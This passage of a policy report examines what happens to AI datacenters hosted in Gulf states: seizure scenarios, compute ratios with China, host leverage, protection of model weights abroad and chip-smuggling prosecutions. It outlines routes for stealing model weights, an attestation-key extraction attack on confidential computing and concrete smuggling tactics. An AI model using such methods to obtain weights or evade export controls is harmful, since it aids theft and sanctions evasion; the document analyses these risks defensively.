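The Gulf states will probably host far less than 25%. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025), which is optimistic about the region, estimates that they could together receive 5–10% of new AI chips over the next decade. Even if they hosted 10% of the world's compute and all seized it at once, the ratio would be 9 to 1.

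A small share of the compute could still be dangerous if, as Patel suggested, what matters is having enough to cross some threshold. Aschenbrenner assumed that a quarter of the compute could run 33 million AI scientists, so 1% could run more than a million. If a million AI scientists can design a new biological weapon, they could do so even if the other side had 99 times as many. The other side's advantage would matter more in a long competition in research or production than in a single dangerous project.

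Either way, the host government needs a model to run on the chips. If the owner deleted the weights in time and the government had no copy, the government would have to use a model that anyone can download. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best such model in October 2026 was as good at cyber tasks as the leading closed models had been six to seven months earlier. A government that seized only the hardware could therefore still run fairly advanced AI.

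### If the chips end up working for China

A host might also let China use the chips. Suppose the American side has 100 units of compute and China has 15, close to Epoch's estimate that the United States has about seven times as much. The table shows how the American lead changes when a host takes some of the 100 units.

| Units seized | US–China ratio if nobody can use them | US–China ratio if China can use all of them |
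|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 4.75 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 1.9 |

Losing 5 units barely changes the ratio if the chips are useless, but it cuts the American lead by more than a quarter if China gets them in working order. An owner who cannot keep a datacenter therefore has a strong reason to disable it.

A transfer helps China more when China has less compute to begin with. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite older estimates of about 75% for the United States and 14% for China, which would give China almost 19 units. Seizing the same 5 units would then reduce the ratio from 5.3 to 4.

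The 1-gigawatt campus, with chips equivalent to about 900,000 H100s, would equal 3 to 5 units on this scale. If China could use all of it, the American lead would fall from 6.7 to between 5.4 and 4.75. The larger drop is more likely, because *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis by Epoch, estimates the world's stock at only 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026. This supports the lower estimate of the world total for July, of which the campus would be a larger share.

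One campus could therefore make a noticeable difference to China, though it would not close the gap. China would also need a way to use it. Brookings notes that chips such as the H100 are small enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's much larger processors are harder to steal. The host could instead leave the servers in place and give Chinese engineers access over the network. The campus would then run on the host's electricity, and the host could later demand something from China for keeping the power on.

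### Running a cluster after the owner has gone

The owner's staff would probably respond to a seizure by locking accounts, deleting data and shutting down the software that manages the machines. The new operators would have to erase the servers, install their own software and work out how tens of thousands of cables connect the servers. Nobody has publicly tested how long this would take. An experienced team with the building's plans might get part of the site working within weeks, but a team without them could need months.

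Seized chips would most likely still run. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its GPUs contained no kill switch, and anyone can download the drivers and CUDA software needed to run them. A seized cluster might not get later firmware updates, including security fixes, but the old versions would keep working. Chips designed by Google or Amazon would probably be harder to use, since few engineers outside those companies have run them on a large scale.

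Hardware failures are frequent in clusters of this size. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. GPU problems caused 59% of them. At the same rate per chip, a training run on all 360,000 chips of the 1-gigawatt campus would stop about every eight minutes. Engineers can limit the damage by saving the model's state often and keeping spare machines ready, but this takes skill and good software.

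Inference is much easier to keep going than training, because a broken server interrupts only the queries it is handling. A host government that could not train a leading model on the campus might still use most of the chips to run one.

Breakdowns alone would take years to make the campus useless. If every GPU problem in Meta's run had destroyed a chip, about 10% of the chips would have been lost per year. The true figure is surely lower, since a restart fixes some faults. Even at 10% a year, 73% of the chips would still work after three years, and technicians could use the broken servers for parts. Cooling pumps, power supplies and network equipment also fail, and some are specific to one server design. China makes many of the optical parts that connect servers, so it could supply some replacements.

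Keeping skilled staff is a bigger problem for a host acting alone, because many of the UAE's specialists trained abroad and could leave. China has engineers who have run large Nvidia clusters for years, using chips bought before the controls or designed to comply with them. Chinese help would make the seizure much more useful to the host, but accepting it would end any hope of repairing relations with Washington.

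Electricity is usually the smallest obstacle for a host government that seizes a datacenter. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize AI infrastructure. The same control also lets officials cut off a datacenter's power.

### A prize that loses value quickly

AI chips typically last three to six years, according to Epoch AI, but their competitive value declines much faster because everyone else keeps buying more. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and the Data Insights page reports that it grew another 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026.

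Suppose a host has seized 25 of 100 units and can get no more chips, while the other side's 75 units grow 2.6-fold a year. The other side's lead would grow from 3 to 1 to almost 8 to 1 after one year and 20 to 1 after two. Even if its units grew only 1.5-fold a year, its lead would be nearly 7 to 1 after two years. The gap would widen further as the host's chips broke.

The owners would also recover faster than the initial ratio suggests. At 2.6-fold annual growth, they would get from 75 units back to 100 in less than four months, and would recover from a loss of 5 units in about 20 days. These figures assume that new datacenters elsewhere open on schedule, and they apply to the American side as a whole. A single company that had put half its chips in the seized datacenter would recover much more slowly, because its competitors would already have reserved most of the new capacity.

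A single seized site would also soon be small compared with the largest training clusters. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the world's largest AI datacenter has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a datacenter that was the world's largest when seized would have less than a tenth of the computing power of the largest one two years later.

The host would therefore gain most in the first year. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, one year of automated research might decide the competition, but in a slow competition the host would get a brief advantage and then fall behind. Even after the chips were outdated, a government could use them to monitor its citizens or to run hacking tools against weakly defended targets for as long as the machines worked.

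### Getting concessions without taking anything

A host government can gain from a datacenter without learning to run it. ChinaTalk pointed out in May 2025 that Gulf governments could cut the power at any time. They could also delay a permit, raise a tax, hold spare parts at customs or demand cheap computing for local companies. Each of these steps is less dramatic than a seizure and can look like ordinary administration.

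The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* explains why such demands become more effective over time. Before construction, a company can make several countries compete for the project. Afterwards, it has already invested in a campus that depends on one grid connection, one water system and one set of permits. The economist Raymond Vernon described the same shift in 1971, mainly in mining and oil, and called it the "obsolescing bargain". Quinn Emanuel earns fees from such disputes and so has an interest in warning about them, but the mechanism is well established.

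The financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues gives an idea of how much a host government could demand. They estimate that a 100-megawatt American datacenter with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity, and that delaying its opening costs the owner about $178 million over the life of the project for a three-month delay and about $550 million for a one-year delay. If these figures were ten times higher for a 1-gigawatt campus abroad, switching it off for a month would cost almost $2 billion in revenue, and the owner would be better off paying anything up to about $1.8 billion to avoid a three-month delay to its opening.

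That is an upper limit. A sensible host would ask for less, because other companies would notice a large demand and might build elsewhere. A host that wants to attract datacenters for decades has more to lose from this than one that already has all the sites it expects to get.

Governments change the terms for existing investors far more often than they seize property. According to Quinn Emanuel, Spain promised solar and wind producers fixed prices for the life of their installations, attracted about €13 billion of foreign investment, and then cut the payments between 2010 and 2014. Italy reduced the guaranteed prices for existing solar plants by 17–25%. Ireland, which had drawn datacenters with low taxes, stopped connecting new ones to the grid around Dublin in 2021. It allowed connections again in December 2025, but required new datacenters to have generators or batteries that could supply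 as much power as they could draw from the grid.

Spain and Ireland are democracies that were responding to real pressure. Spain wanted to save money and Ireland wanted to protect its electricity supply, and neither was trying to influence American policy. Their actions show that an alliance does not guarantee stable terms, but they do not show that an ally would use a datacenter to extract concessions from Washington.

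Which side has more leverage also depends on who paid for the datacenter. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which is comparable to the example, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. In the example, a state-backed local company owns the buildings and chips, so the host would have paid most of a similar cost. The American operator could leave and take its software and customers with it. Shutting the campus down would mainly hurt the host's own company, although the operator would have to find replacement capacity for its customers.

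American companies would, however, have tens of billions of dollars at stake in Abu Dhabi if they received 80% of the chips, as in the reported draft of the 2025 deal. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* raised a third possibility, in which G42 owned the whole cluster and American companies had the exclusive right to rent most of it. That would protect the American companies' capital but make it easier for the Emirati government to use all the chips for one national project.

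ChinaTalk compares the Gulf deals to a bank loan so large that a default would be the bank's problem. An American company that relies on a foreign campus for a tenth of its computing power may lobby Washington on the host's behalf without the host having to make a threat.

The fast pace of datacenter construction weakens the comparison Phillips-Robins and colleagues draw with oil exporters. At 2.6-fold annual growth, the world replaces a 3% loss in less than two weeks, whereas oil production takes years to expand. The host's power would come more from its hold on particular customers, such as a hospital system that has to keep its data inside the country, than from its effect on the world market.

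The concessions might also be military. Brookings warns that if training clusters become concentrated abroad, the United States may have to take on new commitments to defend them. A small state surrounded by stronger neighbors might value such a commitment more than any tax revenue. It would also have good reason to keep the datacenter running, because the United States would have no reason to defend a site it no longer needed.

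### What Washington could withhold

The main counter-threat is to stop supplying new chips. Just Security notes that the United States could limit or withdraw export licences if a Gulf state broke its promises. Approved companies in the UAE have not needed licences since July 2026, so Washington would first have to restore the requirement there.

We can estimate the strength of this threat from the reported 2025 draft, which allowed the UAE 500,000 chips a year, 100,000 of them for G42. If the government seized the other 400,000 from American companies after one year, and Washington ended all deliveries, G42 would get four years' worth of chips at once. But each new generation of chips is faster. If chip speeds kept doubling every 1.43 years, G42's next two annual deliveries would have equaled about 430,000 of the seized chips. Within two years, G42 would therefore have less computing power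 than if deliveries had continued, and the country would also lose taxes, customers and foreign investment.

This calculation favors restraint only if the host doesn't expect AI to become far more important during the two years. A government that believed superintelligence was a year away would care little about chips due after that, so the threat to withhold them would be weakest in the situation that worries Aschenbrenner most. Just Security suggests that a host might try to take control of the chips if AI became strategically important enough.

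For now, China could not replace lost American deliveries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect it to produce only 1–2% as much AI computing power as American chip companies in 2026, and China wants to use those chips at home. The first planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia in 2025, involved 3,000 chips. This counter-threat will weaken if Chinese production grows.

Washington could also cut off software updates, repairs and access to American computing elsewhere. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) describes the United States as assembling the legal tools to cut off that access. It mentions a bill, passed by the House of Representatives in January 2026, that would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to American technology. Europeans who see this as a threat may want more datacenters of their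 own, so even preparing such tools can hurt American diplomacy.

Military protection may matter more than any of this to a Gulf state. The UAE and Qatar host American forces, and Iran attacked targets in both countries in 2026. Neither could easily replace American air defenses. But the United States wants its bases there and would hesitate to give them up over a tax or a delayed permit, so a threat to withdraw protection is believable after an outright seizure but much less so in a smaller dispute.

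Contracts could fill part of that gap with penalties proportionate to the offense. War on the Rocks proposes clauses that automatically reduce a site's computing quota if banned companies or personnel get access, and restore it after inspectors confirm a fix. It also proposes letting operators move work automatically to datacenters in allied countries. Backup capacity would weaken any threat to switch off a site, but operators would have to pay for chips they don't fully use in normal times.

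ChinaTalk has argued that American cloud companies should at least control an off-switch for chips sold to G42. A reliable switch would let the owner make seized chips unusable to anyone, the outcome in the middle column of the table above. It would also let Washington shut down a country's hospitals and banks, and hosts fear that kind of dependence. Some hosts would refuse the chips on those terms, and the Gulf states might have accepted them in 2025 only because they had no alternative supplier.

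### Aircraft, oil fields and a Dutch chip maker

The closest precedent for seizing advanced foreign equipment is Russia's refusal to return leased aircraft. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western sanctions required leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines. In March, Russia passed a law that let the airlines register the planes in Russia and keep flying them. About 400 aircraft stayed in the country. AerCap, the largest lessor, wrote off 113 of them.

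Boeing and Airbus stopped providing parts and support, yet most of the planes continued to fly. Airlines bought parts through other countries and took some from grounded aircraft. This suggests that a determined government could also keep seized datacenters running for some time. But the chips would lose value faster than the planes, because an airliner can carry the same number of passengers for 25 years, while an AI chip competes with much faster ones within two years.

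Russia's airlines had been paying their leases, and the government seized the planes after sanctions had already ended the relationship with the lessors. A host government that has permanently lost access to new chips likewise has little reason to respect the ownership of the old ones. A cutoff is therefore more useful to Washington as a threat than as a first response, and an owner should expect to lose the datacenter if Washington carries it out.

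Oil nationalizations show that a government's gain from seizing foreign property depends heavily on what the owner's side can block. Iran took over the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951. British technicians left, Britain organized a boycott, and Iran's oil exports almost stopped. Two years later, the United States and Britain backed a coup against the prime minister who had led the nationalization. Iran needed foreign buyers and tankers, but a government that seizes a datacenter can use the computing power itself, so a boycott of its output would have much less effect. The government would be more vulnerable than Iran to a cutoff of equipment, because datacenters, unlike oil fields, need a new generation of foreign equipment every two years.

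Saudi Arabia took control of its oil without breaking with the American companies that produced it. It bought the Arabian American Oil Company in stages between 1973 and 1980, and the American partners continued to provide services and buy the oil. A Gulf state could similarly increase its share of a datacenter gradually, by insisting on local ownership whenever the operator wanted more land or power, and each step might be too small to justify the United States cutting off chips.

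In September 2025, the government of the Netherlands, an American ally, issued an order that let it block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based there. It feared that the company's technology and production would move to China, but it did not take ownership. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's plant in China, which packaged most of the company's chips, and European carmakers warned that they would have to halt production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

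The Nexperia case suggests that control over supplies can make a government back down, even on a matter it considers vital. China's threat worked within weeks because carmakers used up chips every day and had few in stock. A datacenter's chips are already installed, so a halt in deliveries would take a year or more to hurt as much. Washington could have that effect sooner only by withholding software, withdrawing staff or using an off-switch.

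Companies that lose property to a foreign government can seek compensation under investment treaties, which usually let them take that government to an international tribunal. At least 2,608 of these treaties are in force, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The United States has none with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar, so to be covered there, an American company would have to invest through a subsidiary in a country that has one. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to arrange this early, because a tribunal may reject a claim if the company restructured after the dispute became foreseeable.

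Tribunals normally award money rather than order a government to return the property. They are also slow. Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips's oil projects in 2007, and a tribunal awarded the company $8.7 billion in 2019. AI chips seized at the start of a dispute that long would be obsolete long before it ended.

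## Protecting model weights in a datacenter abroad

A host government that wants an American AI model can copy the weights without seizing the datacenter or disrupting its operations. It would need chips to run the copy, but a country with a large AI campus has some, and so does China.

### What a host gains from being nearby

A hacker in another country has to find a weakness in the network, reach the servers that hold the weights and send out a very large file without anyone noticing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study based on interviews with about 30 experts, put the weights of leading models at terabytes. Sending 2 terabytes takes about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, and about six months at 1 megabit per second. Developers can therefore slow a theft over the network by limiting how fast data can leave the servers, though this doesn't stop someone from carrying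 out a storage drive. The experts disagreed about whether such limits work and how much they would hamper normal use.

An intruder may need only a few minutes in the building. Even if a machine's data is encrypted, RAND explains, the intruder can leave behind a device or program that collects the keys when an authorized user next logs in. Cleaners and repair crews also have opportunities to do this. Side-channel attacks, which worried Aschenbrenner, could reveal an encryption key, which is very short, but many experts doubt that the signals carry enough data to extract all the weights.

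The host government also has power over the people who work in the datacenter. It controls the local police and can threaten workers with prison or the loss of their visas, whereas a foreign spy who bribes an employee in Virginia risks arrest by the FBI.

Replacement parts pass through the host country's customs and often come from local suppliers, who could tamper with them. To get this kind of access, American and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades read the secret messages of countries that used its products.

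The host government can order the operator to hand over the weights and forbid it to tell the owner. Keeping the decryption keys in the United States would help, because local staff would have no keys to hand over. But a server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so officials with access to a running machine might still be able to get them.

### Five levels of security

RAND proposed five security levels for model weights. Each includes the measures of the levels below it.

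| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard cloud security and multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded datacenters, with weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted processing |
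| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels but not on the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

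RAND's security levels (SLs) are based on the assumption that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. RAND warns that protecting the weights is significantly harder in a country whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. Guards, locks and software that achieve SL4 in Virginia might therefore fall short of it in Abu Dhabi.

Leading developers do not appear to have reached SL4 anywhere. Anthropic strengthened security for its Claude Opus 4 model (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). These protections are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's report on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic said that no leading developer could yet stop those attackers. *Closing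 the AI Security Gap* (2026) also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for AI that can do the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that an earlier version of the policy presented some of the current recommendations as the company's own commitments. Google DeepMind's safety framework has recommended levels from about SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, but recommending a level does not mean that the company meets it.

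Physical security seems to be lagging. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes of highly secure, isolated research systems but had not focused on physical controls to match. It added goals for the physical security of datacenters because it was starting to build its own. The target date for its broad security upgrade is July 2027, although in the same document Anthropic considers it plausible that its AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

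### Encrypted processing and its limits

Confidential computing is the main technical answer to an untrustworthy host. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, and confidential computing tries to protect them during use as well. It works roughly like this:

1. The owner sends the weights to the datacenter in encrypted form and keeps the key elsewhere, for example in the United States.
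2. A processor in the datacenter checks which software is running and signs a statement about it, using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The owner's computer checks the signature and releases the key only if the machine is genuine and runs approved software.
4. The processor decrypts the weights in a protected area that the operator's own administrators cannot read.

The experts in RAND's study overwhelmingly saw this as an important next step, but in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for routine use with leading models.

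The main weakness of confidential computing is that it depends on a secret inside a machine that the host can open. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. With physical access and inexpensive equipment, they recovered the secret that a processor uses to prove it is genuine. Someone who has that secret can make an unprotected machine look protected, and the owner's computer will then send it the key that decrypts the weights. The researchers showed that the attack also undermines the protection of Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on these processors. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to withstand physical attacks.

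Confidential computing is still useful abroad because it makes theft harder for hackers and for local administrators who never open a server. Owners can add cameras, tamper sensors and their own guards, and refuse to send keys to a machine that has been offline without explanation. But these measures would only delay a determined host government, because its police can remove the guards.

### Which models to keep at home

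A more reliable way to protect the most valuable weights is never to send them abroad. Companies could train models and run the strongest ones in the United States, and use foreign datacenters for weaker or older models. CNAS recommends a version of this, in which the most advanced training stays in the United States and its closest allies, and other partners get "subfrontier" computing. This is also one possible answer to Brookings's question about which work can go to which country.

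Developers already have models that don't need to be near customers. Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026) that it trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release. It would lose no sales by keeping their weights in the US.

Inference, the work that could go abroad, may account for more than half of the energy used for training and inference combined. Brookings cites a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that inference will use more energy than training from 2027. It also cites a less certain assessment by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, who think developers might respond to higher demand by training even larger models.

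A rule that banned training abroad but allowed inference would not keep the newest weights at home, because researchers also use inference to test unreleased models and to produce training material. Brookings therefore classes inference for research, along with training, as especially sensitive.

A better rule would list the model versions that a company may store at each site, regardless of what the chips are used for. The models' owner could enforce this by releasing decryption keys only for approved versions. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. That could help an owner detect whether the weights had been swapped or altered, but a government that didn't trust the owner would need its own way to check.

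Regulators would also have to define a "weaker" model by its weights. According to rud.is, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organizations because of its hacking ability, but the model has the same weights as Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public. Fable 5 just has more filters to block dangerous requests. Someone who stole its weights could run them without the filters, so a datacenter that serves Fable 5 also holds the restricted model.

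Age is a more useful criterion, because freely downloadable models are only six to seven months behind closed ones at cyber tasks. A thief who wanted a hacking tool would gain little from a closed model older than that. The minimum age might have to be higher for other dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, where the gap could be different.

Customers want the newest models, though, and seven months is a long time in this market. Many of them could use those models over the network. Abu Dhabi is about 4,800 kilometers from Frankfurt, a round trip of about 50 milliseconds through optical fiber. Real cable routes are longer, but the delay is still small for a model that takes several seconds to answer. It would matter more for live conversation or controlling machines.

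Distance is a bigger problem for hospitals, banks and government agencies that have to keep their data in the country. They could use an older American model locally, or choose a Chinese one if it is better. The datacenter's owner would also object, because it would have trouble filling a 1-gigawatt campus with work for last year's models. If only one American company held back its newest weights, customers could switch to another that didn't, so the restriction would probably have to apply to all American developers, with an exception for close allies.

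### The case that location hardly matters

Critics of the siting argument can point out that US datacenters are vulnerable too. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay from November 2025, argues that teams at Google and Amazon could get Claude's weights if their executives supported it, because those companies own the machines that run the model. The essay guesses that Microsoft's datacenters made the weights available to still more people. Amazon designs its servers so that its employees have no administrator access to customers' data, and an outside security firm found no gaps in that design. But the design mainly protects against people who use the system normally, not against a skilled team that takes a server apart.

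Most of the known incidents support the critics, because they did not require access to a foreign datacenter. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about its technology. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors had used a stolen access key to reach Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors did not take the weights.

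RAND mentions two cases in which the weights of a leading or near-leading model leaked. Meta's LLaMA spread online in 2023 after the company gave it to outside researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked after an early customer received it. In both cases, the weights leaked through people who had received them legitimately. Companies that install models on a customer's own servers face the same risk in any country.

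Chinese developers can also copy part of a model's ability without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. In a September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic accused Chinese companies including Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing this, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic treats about 10,000 collected exchanges as enough for a serious attempt. The company expects its defenses against distillation to make stealing the weights more attractive.

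No theft of a leading model's weights from a foreign datacenter appears to be publicly known. This is only weak evidence that foreign sites are safe, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew about had never become public.

Moving a datacenter from a hedging state to the United States would affect the main risks in different ways.

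| Way to get the model or its secrets | Effect of moving the site to the United States |
|---|---|
| Order from the host government | Removes it |
| Physical access to the machines | Much harder, since spies would have to break in on American soil |
| Bribing or threatening staff | Harder, though a foreign state can still threaten relatives abroad |
| Tampering with parts | Somewhat harder, but American sites also use Chinese components |
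| Hacking over the network | Almost no effect |
| Distillation | No effect |
| Learning research methods from employees | Almost no effect |

The last row matters because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains, someone can pass on a valuable method in a brief conversation. A foreign site that only serves customers should contain few of these secrets, and most of the people who know them work elsewhere.

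RAND's 2024 study lists 38 methods of stealing model weights. Twelve involve physical access or recruiting and manipulating people, and the rest are mainly digital or involve suppliers. This suggests that moving a datacenter would leave many of these methods available, though the count does not show how likely each is to succeed.

Moving the datacenter home will reduce the risk of theft more if developers get better at keeping hackers out. As an invented example, suppose hackers have a 50% chance of stealing a model over the network, and the host has an independent 30% chance of stealing it through local access. The total risk is 65%, because the model stays safe only if both attempts fail (0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35). Moving the site home and removing the local risk would reduce the total to 50%. If better security had already cut the network risk to 5%, the move would reduce the total from 33.5%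 to 5%. The critics' argument is therefore strongest while digital security is poor.

The comparison also depends on how well the American site is secured. rud.is reports that Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent as it adds computing capacity from providers with uneven security. A hastily built datacenter in Texas could be less secure against Chinese hackers than a carefully run one in Abu Dhabi, although it would still be better protected from the Emirati government.

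## Detecting and preventing chip smuggling

Smuggled chips, unlike copied model weights, have to cross borders physically, which gives sellers, customs officers and inspectors several chances to stop them. Smugglers usually buy the chips and lie about where they are going, rather than steal them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) suggests that customers in China may pay up to twice the manufacturer's price. The manufacturer is paid whether or not its chips are smuggled, which weakens its incentive to ask where they are going.

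### From an American factory to a Chinese buyer

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the alleged scheme:

1. Liaw and the manager had a company in Southeast Asia order servers with Nvidia chips, supposedly for its own use. It bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025.
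2. They and the company's executives prepared false papers naming it as the end user, so that Super Micro would approve the orders.
3. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the company in Southeast Asia.
4. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.
5. When auditors came, they saw thousands of non-working replicas. Before a Commerce Department inspection, the broker and another man used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas.

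Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

Somebody had a chance to catch the servers at every stage of such a route.

| Step | Check that should catch it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A front company places a large order | The seller asks whether the buyer has a datacenter with enough power | Salespeople want the deal, and insiders can help forge the answers |
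| The servers leave for a third country | Officials review a licence application | In 2024 and 2025, most sales to countries such as Malaysia needed no licence |
| Someone repacks or relabels the servers | Customs officers compare the boxes with the papers | Officers open few boxes, and the papers may be false too |
| The servers enter China | Analysts compare the two countries' trade records | A mismatch appears months later and names nobody |
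| An inspector visits the buyer | The inspector checks serial numbers and turns the machines on | A buyer with advance notice can prepare replicas |

Probably the cheapest check is for the seller to ask for the buyer's electricity contract before accepting an order this large. Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company could not have stored or used all the servers it bought. Epoch estimates that those servers held about 80,000 chips, which would need well over 100 megawatts in a working datacenter. Asking for the contract only helps if the seller wants to know the answer, and in this case the seller's co-founder allegedly helped deceive its compliance staff.

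Buyers can easily defeat inspections they know about in advance. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Congress in 2025 about smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. Nvidia inspects some large orders itself. One broker told reporters that his $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company had triggered a mandatory visit, but Epoch counts those chips as smuggled.

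In the CSIS study *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas proposes that only certified distributors sell the chips, and that approved logistics companies carry tagged shipments and tell BIS about any that do not arrive on time. This would help against smugglers who divert a shipment on its way to the buyer. It would do less against the scheme alleged in the Super Micro case, in which the servers reached the named buyer before they went to China. To detect that kind of scheme, BIS would also need to know what left the buyer's warehouse.

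### What the prosecutions have established

The Super Micro case has produced one conviction so far. The broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*) and is awaiting trial. The Taiwan manager, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, is still at large.

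A smaller case in Texas is further along. Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 after exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. Prosecutors alleged that others in the same network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a third case, in which the FBI arrested three people in March 2026 over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. They had allegedly signed false statements that the servers were not going to China. In October, federal agents arrested the owner of a California company accused of helping smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

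These cases are good evidence about methods, but much weaker evidence about the total. Each investigation shows only the smugglers who got caught.

### Estimating the volume

Three research groups have tried to estimate total chip smuggling. In a working paper, CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure through 2025. Epoch's estimate, the newest, covers chips that physically entered China but not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

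| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

To estimate how many chips had been smuggled, Epoch first added up those that prosecutors or journalists had described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, giving a median estimate of about 530,000.

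For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might handle. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, most of them handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for chips that bypass such sellers. This gave a median of about 700,000. The two methods give roughly similar results, but Epoch borrowed much of the second method from CNAS, so the three groups' estimates are not independent.

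The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch's median guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range is 10% to 80%. The same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a 10% detection rate as at an 80% rate.

Trade statistics offer a partial check on smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A smuggler has a reason to lie to Malaysian customs but less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because China does not ban the sale of these chips. The $3.2 billion gap would equal about 100,000 chips at roughly $31,000 each, the average implied by Epoch's figures for the Super Micro case. But countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods that only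 pass through a port.

Epoch's median estimate is about 3% of the world's computing power at the time. Even its low estimate is more than 160 times the number of H100s traced to China in Hao Global's plea deal.

### The allegations about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, is the second-largest entry in Epoch's list. Bloomberg reported that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 might have gone to China, or they could have been in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

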